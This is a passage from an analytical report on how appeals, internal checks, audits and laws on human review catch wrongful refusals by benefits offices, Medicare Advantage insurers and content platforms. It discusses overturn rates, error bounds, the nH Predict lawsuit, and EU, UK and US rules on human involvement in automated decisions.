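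How well an internal review works depends largely on whether reviewers gather evidence. In 2015, DWP took an average of 5.3 days to complete an ESA reconsideration. Its officials told the Social Security Advisory Committee that they had stopped routinely phoning claimants for more evidence. One adviser described cases in which DWP rejected a request the same afternoon, without waiting for further evidence the claimant had promised. In 2019, DWP began contacting PIP claimants for further evidence where appropriate, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December.

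The timing suggests that the calls helped, but DWP did not test them against a comparison group. The success rate later fell again, to 26 per cent in the quarter to April 2026. US reconsiderations also depend on new evidence. In the inspector general's sample of 100 successful claims, 63 succeeded mainly because of additional medical evidence and 13 mainly because the second examiner had a different opinion.

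DWP could still catch more errors after a claimant appealed. Before a hearing, it changed the award in the claimant's favour in 19 per cent of appeals against first PIP decisions and 45 per cent of appeals against later reviews of an award. People who gave up after the reconsideration did not get this third look at their case.

### When a routine check leaves more errors

A routine check places no extra burden on the people affected, and it can help those who would never appeal. But it can leave more errors uncorrected if it makes people less likely to appeal, or appeal reviewers less likely to find mistakes.

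Without a routine check, appeals correct a share *a* × *q* of wrongful refusals, so 1 − *aq* remain. Suppose a check catches a share *s* of them before the decisions go out. Appeals then correct a share *a*′*q*′ of the rest, where *a*′ and *q*′ are the new participation and detection rates. If neither stage reverses a correct refusal, the check reduces errors only if

(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*′*q*′) < 1 − *aq*

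The table applies this to 1,000 wrongful refusals and a check that catches half of them.

| *aq* without the check | *a*′*q*′ with the check | Errors left without the check | Errors left with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 920 | 460 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 920 | 500 |

If appeals would have corrected 80 per cent of errors, the check increases errors once *a*′*q*′ falls below 0.6. If they would have corrected only 8 per cent, the check reduces errors even if everyone stops appealing. A check cannot increase errors if it catches a larger share of them than appeals used to correct. An organisation that receives few appeals therefore has little reason to worry that a good check will discourage them.

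A check removes the easiest errors first, so the detection rate can fall even if everyone is as careful as before. This effect alone cannot leave more errors than before, because any error the check catches is a gain if every remaining person is as likely to appeal and win as they would have been without it. The check does harm only if it makes people with the same cases less likely to appeal, or makes reviewers less likely to see that those people are right.

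### Lower hopes and deferential reviewers

A refusal letter with the line "a member of staff has checked this decision" could persuade a wrongly refused person that an appeal is pointless. In the numerical example, a check that catches half of the errors reduces the share of wrongful refusals from 10 to about 5 per cent, so someone who isn't sure whether she qualifies has good reason to be less hopeful. The applicant with a termination letter has no reason to be less hopeful, but she may not realise that the checker saw only the outdated register.

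No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a sentence reduces appeals. The closest evidence is from the interviews with PIP claimants. After reading in the refusal letter that DWP had gone through all the medical letters, one claimant concluded that there was no point in sending more. The claimant still requested a reconsideration, but the reviewer had less evidence as a result. A check could also encourage appeals if it led to clearer reasons, because people could then see what the checker had missed.

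Appeal reviewers may find it harder to overturn a refusal that a colleague has already confirmed. The experiments on deference described earlier tested reactions to one previous assessment, and no comparable experiment appears to have tested whether a second person's agreement makes reviewers more deferential.

The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper on content moderation, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that a platform's second reviewers are not independent, because they share its policy, training and tools. For example, a checker who follows the faulty manual described earlier will confirm every refusal that wrongly counts redundancy pay as salary. An appeal reviewer who treats each confirmation as independent evidence will be too reluctant to reverse the refusal.

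UK tribunals show that a reviewer can still reverse a decision after two earlier refusals. DWP has usually refused a claimant twice before a PIP hearing, yet the tribunal finds for the claimant in 65 per cent of cases. Its judges are independent and can question claimants in person. In a 2012 DWP pilot, convincing oral evidence was the main reason for 63 per cent of the overturned decisions for which judges gave one. An internal reviewer who sees only the file may defer more to the earlier refusals.

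### A random check that made no difference

The best evidence on the effects of a routine check comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' benefits appeals. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. If staff lawyers found a legal error in a draft, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct it before the decision went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce remands, in which a higher court sends a case back for a new decision.

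Because the selection was random, decisions that went through the check should otherwise have been similar to those that did not. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this similarity to measure the check's effect in data on nearly 600,000 cases. They found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed or remanded the Board's decisions, and their estimates were precise.

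This result suggests that the check removed few of the errors that the court would later find, so *s* was close to zero for those errors. It gives little information about errors in cases that nobody appealed. It is also weak evidence on whether a check lowers people's hopes, because veterans' hopes could change in this way only if they knew which decisions the lawyers had reviewed. If the chance of selection made judges more careful with every draft, comparing selected and unselected cases would not reveal that effect.

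Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design. The Board used the reviews to calculate its accuracy rate, so correcting more errors meant reporting a lower rate. Suppose 40 of 100 drafts contain a mistake serious enough for a court to send the case back. If the lawyers flag all 40, the Board has to report 60 per cent accuracy. If they flag only the six most blatant, it can report 94 per cent, but the other 34 drafts go out uncorrected.

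The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 94 per cent, which is the accuracy rate the Board claimed, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). In the article, David Ames, a co-author of the study and former head of the Board's quality review office, said that it had wasted talented lawyers on an essentially arbitrary number when they could have been working to reduce errors.

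The Board still checks a random sample of drafts each month and tracks the outcomes of its decisions in court. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of its most common errors.

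## Reading appeal and overturn rates

Regulators, journalists and managers often judge an appeal process by its *appeal rate*, the share of refusals that people appeal, and its overturn rate. Neither rate measures how often the first decision is wrong.

A low appeal rate can mean that few people have anything to contest, or that people don't know they can appeal, expect to lose, or can't afford to try. A high overturn rate can mean that the first decisions are poor, or that only people with strong cases appeal. The table shows two invented organisations whose reviewers have a detection rate of 0.8. In both, nobody appeals a correct refusal.

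| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 100% | 10% |
| Appeals | 500 | 500 |
| Reversals | 400 | 400 |
| **Appeal rate** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Overturn rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Wrongful refusals left standing | 100 | 4,600 |

Both organisations would publish the same two rates, although B makes ten times as many mistakes and leaves 46 times as many uncorrected. The overturn rate can also change while the number of wrongful refusals stays the same. In the earlier case with 1,000 wrongful refusals, the rate fell from 80 to 45 per cent when some rightly refused people began to appeal.

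### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the public Medicare programme. They require doctors to get approval before providing some treatments, a process called prior authorisation. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the published figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones.

The newest figures with full counts are for 2024. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7 per cent). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

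These rates imply about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed about 9 per cent of all denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. Even if we assume that every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, the appeal statistics are consistent with any error rate from 9 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

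Comparing types of care shows how misleading the overturn rate can be. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures for three kinds of care patients may need after a hospital stay. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of all denials reversed |
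|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Insurers reversed a similar share of all denials for the three types of care, although decisions about skilled nursing look by far the worst when judged by the overturn rate, which counts only appealed denials. Per 100 requests, insurers reversed about 8 denials for long-term care hospitals but only 2 for skilled nursing.

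A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Insurers may also reverse a denial for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to grant nearly all of them.

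The independent reviewer could also make insurers examine appeals more carefully, as the health department's inspector general has suggested. Either effect might help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold through the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces. Neither of the other two programmes automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

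Those 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The fall from 80.7 to 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage does not show that appeals became less successful, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers. KFF also weighted that figure by each insurer's enrolment, since insurers had to publish percentages but not counts. An insurer that reports overturning 0 per cent of appealed denials doesn't have to disclose whether it received any appeals.

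### The claim that an algorithm had a 90 per cent error rate

A widely repeated error rate for a health insurance algorithm is actually an overturn rate. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and knew that it had a 90 per cent error rate.

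The complaint bases this figure on its allegation that over 90 per cent of patient claim denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or hearings before a federal judge. It makes this allegation "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but have not yet proved it. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, but the source it cites covers ACA marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage, where the appeal rate in 2024 was more than 50 times as high.

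Even if both figures were right, they would not establish a 90 per cent error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, but nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong.

Government figures provide better evidence than the complaint. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, handled half of these requests for various insurers and denied 14 per cent of that half. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 per cent of its own appealed skilled nursing denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

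The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed were also a concern. Both conclusions are reasonable, but patients and doctors appealed only 18 per cent of all skilled nursing denials, so the overall error rate depends mostly on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. If a tenth of them were, about 25 per cent of all denials were wrong, and if nine tenths were, the total was about 91 per cent. The plaintiffs argue that many patients were too ill or too poorly informed to appeal, which would make the higher figure more plausible, but the appeal data cannot confirm it.

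An error rate for denials also differs from an error rate for the tool. Since naviHealth approved 86 per cent of the admission requests, wrongful denials could have affected at most 14 per cent of them. Measuring nH Predict's accuracy would require comparing the care it predicted with the care patients turned out to need. The inspector general's summary doesn't specify which denials the tool influenced. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth denies using it to decide coverage.

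The court may never need to settle the 90 per cent claim. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the lawsuit but let the breach-of-contract claims continue, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. These claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that doctors and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how it built the tool and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors.

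UnitedHealth Group denied both the 90 per cent error rate and the 0.2 per cent appeal rate in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It added that the allegation about reversals seemed to rely on data from the whole market. The court had not yet certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients.

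### What reversals can prove

Appeals can still show that a system makes too many mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues derive this in a purely theoretical paper about posts that a platform removes automatically. All three work for Meta, which runs this kind of system.

Suppose a platform reverses 47,000 removals after appeals. If each reversal corrected a mistake, the platform made at least 47,000 mistakes, whether or not the people who appealed were typical. If wrongly treated users had appealed less often, this minimum would be lower but still valid. Appeals can therefore give a minimum number of errors even when they can't be used to estimate the total.

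The formula is

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*

*F* is the number of wrongful removals, *R* is the number of reversals, and *ε* is the share of reversals that did not correct a genuine mistake. A platform can compare this minimum with its *error budget*, the share of removals it has said may be wrong. If it made *D* removals and its error budget is *b*, it missed its target when

(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*

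In the paper's example, the platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 removals and has an error budget of 3 per cent. The reversals amount to 4.7 per cent of removals, so the platform has missed its target unless many of them were not genuine corrections. The budget allows 30,000 mistakes, so the conclusion holds as long as *ε* is below

1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%

Publishing this break-even value lets readers judge the conclusion without knowing the true value of *ε*. They only have to decide whether more than a third of the reversals could plausibly have been something other than genuine corrections.

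The bound relies on several assumptions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the *D* removals, and the platform counts each removal only once.
- The reviewer used the same evidence, rules and standard of proof as the first decision.
- Apart from the share *ε*, a reversal means that the removal was wrong under the platform's own rules.
- The platform set its error budget before it knew the results, and the budget applies to this particular set of removals.

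The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal to finish, because a partial count is also a minimum. In the example, the platform would exceed its budget after about 64 per cent of the 47,000 reversals.

The bound also holds when reviewers wrongly uphold removals, but it becomes less informative. There is some evidence that reviewers make this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures from the first half of 2025, when out-of-court bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52 per cent of the disputes they closed. The users in these disputes chose to take their cases further, so the figure is not a general error rate for platforms' reviews.

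A similar method applies to harmful posts that a platform wrongly leaves up. If users report 140,000 posts that the platform then agrees it should have removed, it missed at least that many. Even if all one million of its removals were right, it caught at most 87.7 per cent of the posts that broke its rules (1,000,000 / 1,140,000). This calculation requires *D* to include every removal of such posts, whichever system made it.

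### When the bound fails

New evidence is the main problem in interpreting overturn rates for benefits and insurance decisions. If 20,000 of the platform's 47,000 reversals relied on information it did not have at first, the other 27,000 would be 2.7 per cent of removals, which is within the 3 per cent budget.

The applicant with a termination letter falls into this category. The refusal was wrongful because it didn't match the true facts, but the benefits office may have read its outdated register correctly. An office that wants to test how well its system reads the available evidence should leave her case out of *R*. If it also wants to count errors from outdated records, it can include her case, as long as the letter shows she had already lost her job when the office refused her.

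The reversals counted must also be reversals of the removals counted. Many organisations count every reversal made in a given month, even when the original decision came from an earlier month. If 25,000 of the platform's 47,000 reversals concerned older removals, only 22,000 would apply to the current million. The total might also include posts that the platform restored in bulk after fixing a fault. When the check finds a problem, Agarwal and colleagues think such a mismatch is the most likely explanation, so the platform should rule it out first. If the platform can't match its reversals to its removals, that is a defect worth reporting.

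The bound also fails when reviewers are lenient. A reviewer who restores every doubtful post will reverse some correct removals, and an insurer that grants appeals to avoid an outside review will reverse some correct denials. Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers had promised that at most 5 per cent of their denials would be wrong. They reversed about 9 per cent in 2024, so the promise would appear broken unless more than 46 per cent of the reversals were not genuine corrections. That is possible, since many reversals might rest on late documents or strategic concessions. An insurer could estimate *ε* by having experts re-examine a random sample of successful appeals using only the original evidence, without telling them the outcome.

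### Why a low number of reversals proves nothing

Suppose the benefits office in the numerical case has an error budget of 5 per cent of its refusals, or 500 errors, but makes 1,000. If everyone who is wrongly refused appeals, reviewers reverse 800 refusals, which is enough to show that the office missed its target. If only half appeal, reviewers reverse 400, and the office appears to have met its target although it made just as many errors.

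Comparing reversals with an error budget sometimes cannot reveal a problem, however bad the decisions were. If a platform lets users appeal only 2 per cent of its removals, it can reverse at most 2 per cent of them, which will never exceed an error budget of 3 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an organisation should report such results as "uninformative" and decide in advance which results will count as such. A larger error budget makes more results uninformative.

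The check also misses errors that reviewers share with the first decision-maker, such as those caused by the faulty manual described earlier.

An organisation can avoid a bad result by granting fewer appeals. If the platform in the example told its reviewers to be stricter and they reversed 29,000 removals instead of 47,000, reversals would fall to 2.9 per cent and the check would not detect a problem. If all 47,000 removals were wrong, 18,000 more users would be left with a wrongful removal. A fall in reversals therefore needs an explanation before anyone treats it as an improvement.

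Whether combining reversals with an audit helps depends on how one compares them. Suppose an audit of a random sample puts an upper limit of 60,000 on the platform's mistakes, with 97.5 per cent confidence. One could raise an alarm whenever reversals exceed that limit. But if moderation got worse, an accurate audit would produce a higher limit, and the alarm would not go off. Agarwal and colleagues show that, if their other assumptions hold, the alarm can go off only when the audit's limit is too low, which happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The alarm can therefore reveal faulty measurements or mismatched records, but not poor moderation.

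### Auditing the decisions nobody appealed

A random audit of the refusals that nobody appealed can supply the missing information. Suppose only a tenth of the 1,000 wrongly refused people in the numerical case appeal. The office receives 100 appeals and reverses 80 refusals, leaving 9,900 refusals unappealed.

Experts re-examine a random sample of 500 of the 9,900 unappealed refusals and find that 45 were wrongful. This gives an estimated error rate of 9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6.8 to 11.8 per cent, or about 890 people, and plausibly between 670 and 1,170. The experts also re-examine the 20 refusals that reviewers upheld on appeal and find that all were wrongful. Adding these and the 80 reversals gives an estimated total of 990 wrongful refusals.

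| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overturn rate | 80% |
| Reversals as a share of all refusals | 0.8% |
| Share of refusals that were wrongful, estimated with the audit | 9.9% (7.7% to 12.7%) |

The true error rate in this example is 10 per cent. Using the overturn rate as the error rate would give a figure eight times too high, while counting only reversals as errors would give one 12 times too low. The audit also suggests that around 10 per cent of wrongly refused people appealed (100 of about 990), with a plausible range of 8 to 13 per cent.

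At 14 minutes per case, as in the review of default judgments described earlier, the audit would take about 117 hours. Halving the margin of error would require about four times as many cases. The office would also need a larger sample to learn about a small group. If only 25 of the 500 cases involve foreign payslips, the audit will give only a rough estimate of how accurately the system reads them.

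A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the auditors' mistakes. If they wrongly classified 5 per cent of the 455 correct refusals as errors, they would report about 68 wrongful refusals instead of 45, and the estimate would rise from 9 to almost 14 per cent. They could also underestimate the error rate by looking only at the file, because they would have to contact applicants or employers to find errors caused by outdated records.

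*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports an expert review of a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The reviewers estimated that 13 per cent of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

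In 2014–2016, insurers overturned about 75 per cent of the denials that patients and providers appealed. In 2018, they reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million prior authorisation denials, or about 6 per cent. These two figures and the audit's cover different periods and insurers, and the 75 per cent also includes denials of payment for care already provided. But only the audit estimates how often denials were wrong, and its estimate is far below the 75 per cent overturned on appeal.

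The audit also found errors that an insurer's own reviewers could easily have missed on appeal. Some insurers had applied requirements that were not in Medicare's rules, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A reviewer who applied the same requirement would have upheld the denial. In other cases, insurers said documents were missing, but the auditors found enough evidence in the file. So a denial that an insurer blamed on missing paperwork and later reversed may have been wrong when it was made.

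### What EU reporting rules make checkable

The EU's Digital Services Act, which also gives users a right to complain, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. A 2024 regulation also requires platforms to report *precision*, the share of removals that were right, and *recall*, the share of rule-breaking posts that they removed, and to explain how they calculated each figure.

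Readers can therefore find out whether a figure comes from a random sample or from complaints. This matters because the rules don't specify which a platform must use, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. If the platform in their example defined accuracy as the share of removals it had not reversed, it would report 95.3 per cent. It could raise this to 97.1 per cent by granting only 29,000 appeals, without improving any of its decisions. Nobody could use its complaint record to challenge the figure, because the figure is calculated from that record.

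If the platform instead estimates precision from a random sample, readers can compare that estimate with the number of reversals. Suppose it reports a precision of 98 per cent for its million removals, which implies about 20,000 mistakes, but also reports that it reversed 47,000 of those removals. Unless more than 57 per cent of the reversals were of correct removals, something is probably wrong with the sample or the records. The comparison doesn't show which, and it works only if the platform publishes reversals for the same set of removals.

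The rules do not require a platform to set an accuracy target in advance, so a reader can check whether the platform's figures are consistent, but not whether it met a target it had committed to. Agarwal and colleagues propose requiring platforms to publish a target. Because a platform could choose one it is sure to meet, they suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change.

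Users file enough appeals for such checks to be useful. According to Commission figures, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems over two years, and platforms overturned about 30 per cent of them. These totals combine many platforms and types of post, so they don't show whether any one platform met its target. Nobody appears to have applied the check to a platform's real records yet, and it will be little use if reversals usually stay far below platforms' error budgets.

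### The minimum an operator should publish

An operator should publish counts as well as percentages, and every count should refer to the same set of first decisions. The table lists the minimum an operator should publish about refusals, with results from the example in which a tenth of wrongly refused people appeal. To measure wrongful grants as well, an operator needs a separate random audit of its approvals.

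| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusals in a stated period, by type of decision | 10,000 |
| Refusals that people could appeal | 10,000 |
| Appeals against those refusals | 100 |
| Reversals, with separate counts for new evidence and for concessions | 80 |
| Audit of unappealed refusals: sample size, errors found and interval | 500 sampled, 45 wrongful, 6.8% to 11.8% |
| Audit of refusals upheld on appeal | 20 examined, 20 wrongful |
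| Maximum share of wrongful refusals, set in advance | 5% |

Reporting by type of decision is necessary because an overall figure can hide large differences, as the figures for skilled nursing and long-term care hospitals show. The inspector general has recommended that CMS, which runs Medicare, regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect data by plan and type of service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

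Someone outside the organisation should set the sample size and the period in advance, because a small audit can hide a missed target. In the example, reversals amount to 0.8 per cent of refusals, so they cannot show whether the office met its 5 per cent target. The office almost certainly missed it, because the low end of the audit's estimated range is 7.7 per cent. If the office had audited only 50 unappealed refusals and found 4 errors, the range would have been about 4 to 20 per cent, and the office could still have claimed that it met the target.

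## What the law requires of the review stage

Few laws require organisations to publish all those figures. They mostly regulate when a human has to look at an automated decision.

Some laws require a human to be involved before a decision takes effect. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires this when a delivery or taxi app closes a worker's account, and a new California law will require it for many dismissals. Like a routine check, such a rule can help people who would never appeal. Other laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, which corrects errors only for those who ask. California's privacy regulations let a business choose between allowing people to opt out of automated decisions in advance and offering them an appeal to a human.

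| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When a human has to look |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Applies since 2018 | Before the decision, or on request where full automation is allowed |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Applies to all covered platforms since February 2024 | When a user complains |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Before a platform suspends or closes an account, and again on request |
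| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | New rules apply since 5 February 2026 | On request |
| US Medicare Advantage rules | In force | Before a denial on medical grounds, and again on appeal |
| California privacy regulations | Start 1 January 2027 | On appeal, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | On request, where commercially reasonable |
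| California Senate Bill 947 | Starts 1 July 2027 | Before discipline or dismissal that relies mainly on a system |

### A human before the decision

Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The staff who oversee the system need training and the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This reduces the pressure on reviewers to uphold every decision. Workers generally need a national law before they can use the directive against a private company. Those in countries that missed the December deadline may have to wait for one.

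California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on one, a human must corroborate the result, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The law does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could try to avoid the check by claiming the system was only one of several influences.

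The human reviewer can use either the data behind the system's output or other material, such as personnel files and witness interviews. In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), a system reads timecards and labels an employee as chronically absent, but the employee's file shows protected leave. The reviewer will see the mistake if they open the file, but will probably confirm it if they only recheck the timecards.

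Employers must notify employees in writing that they relied mainly on a system, and employees can ask for a description of their own data that it used. These rights could help someone spot an error, but they don't include a right to a second decision. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

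Health insurance has similar rules. Before a Medicare Advantage plan denies care as medically unnecessary, federal regulations require a doctor or other professional with relevant expertise to review the request. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires a clinician to make such decisions and to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed refusals without opening the file, as at Cigna, would not meet that standard, but the patient has no easy way to find out whether the doctor opened it.

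### How much human involvement is enough

Under the GDPR and the UK Act, the right to human intervention applies only to solely automated decisions. An organisation could therefore try to avoid the right by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose loan application was later refused, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Someone with an incorrect score can therefore contest it with the agency, but may then also have to ask the lender to reconsider. That second procedure may put some people off.

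The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the clearest ruling on nominal human review in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge. An organisation that relies on human involvement should therefore be able to prove it with records of what the reviewer did.

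EU data protection authorities had already set a similar standard in their 2018 guidelines. They expect the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. California's privacy regulations similarly require the person to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a human review that meets these conditions takes place beforehand, the regulations' automated-decision duties do not apply.

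In the UK, an organisation deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so they could widen or narrow the right to an appeal review without a new Act.

Colorado avoids much of this dispute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* grants a right to review if a system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, even if an employee signed off on the decision. But the law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, so companies may still argue about whether a summary influenced the result.

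### Review on request

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must normally respond within a month, and it can charge a fee only if the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

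The UK's reform allows more decisions to be solely automated, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a solely automated decision must tell the person about it, let them respond and offer human intervention. The reform could replace some human checks with reviews on request. Even with equally good reviewers, reviews on request would correct as many errors as those checks only if every wrongly refused person appealed.

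A legal right to review does not guarantee that a company provides one. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had no procedures for riders to obtain human intervention or contest its algorithms' decisions, including decisions that excluded them from work.

Colorado's law defines the review in more detail. The reviewer must have training, consider any available, relevant primary evidence, and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output", which addresses the deference described earlier. But the company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

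In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules for applying this test. A company would have to weigh the harm to the person, whether it could be undone, the value of examining further evidence, and the cost of the review. The draft presumed a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing. The final rules, adopted on 19 November, also include harm and cost among the factors. A company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

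The test protects people least when their losses are small, which is also when they are least likely to appeal. If a review costs a company 40 in staff time, the company can more easily call it unreasonable when a customer has lost 60 than when she has lost 1,000. The same fault may have cost 1,000 other customers 60 each, but the August draft's list of factors did not include the number of other people affected.

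Colorado's law also has large gaps. It treats many insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate state law on algorithms, and it largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. The law covers public benefits, but the department's October cover letter said state and local governments are exempt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The woman in the earlier example who was refused a benefit therefore could not use this law against a state benefits office.

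A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. It does not itself give individuals a right to sue. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* says that agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

### An appeal instead of an opt-out

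California's privacy regulations let people opt out of automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A business does not have to offer this opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider the information the person provides, and have the authority to overturn the decision. The regulations do not cover insurance or public benefits. They apply only to businesses that fall under the state's privacy law because of their size or another criterion (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

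An opt-out and an appeal help different people. Someone has to opt out before she knows the result, and the applicant with an outdated salary record has no reason to expect a problem. She can appeal after she is refused and submit her termination letter. But a person who opts out gets a human decision that isn't influenced by an earlier refusal.

Suppose 20,000 people apply, and the system would wrongly refuse 1,000 of them. The table is based on three assumptions: humans have a detection rate of 0.8 whether people opt out or appeal, people who opt out are typical of all applicants, and only wrongly refused people appeal.

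| What the business offers | Share who use it | Human decisions or reviews | Wrongful refusals avoided or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 3% of applicants | 600 | 24 |
| Appeal | 10% of wrongly refused people | 100 | 80 |
| Appeal | 2% of wrongly refused people | 20 | 16 |

Here an appeal removes more errors than an opt-out if a larger share of wrongly refused people use it. An appeal also requires much less work, and the exception does not depend on how many people appeal, so a business has a good reason to choose an appeal even when hardly anyone uses it.

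### What people learn about the decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may help, because someone with an outdated salary record could then see that the salary was decisive.

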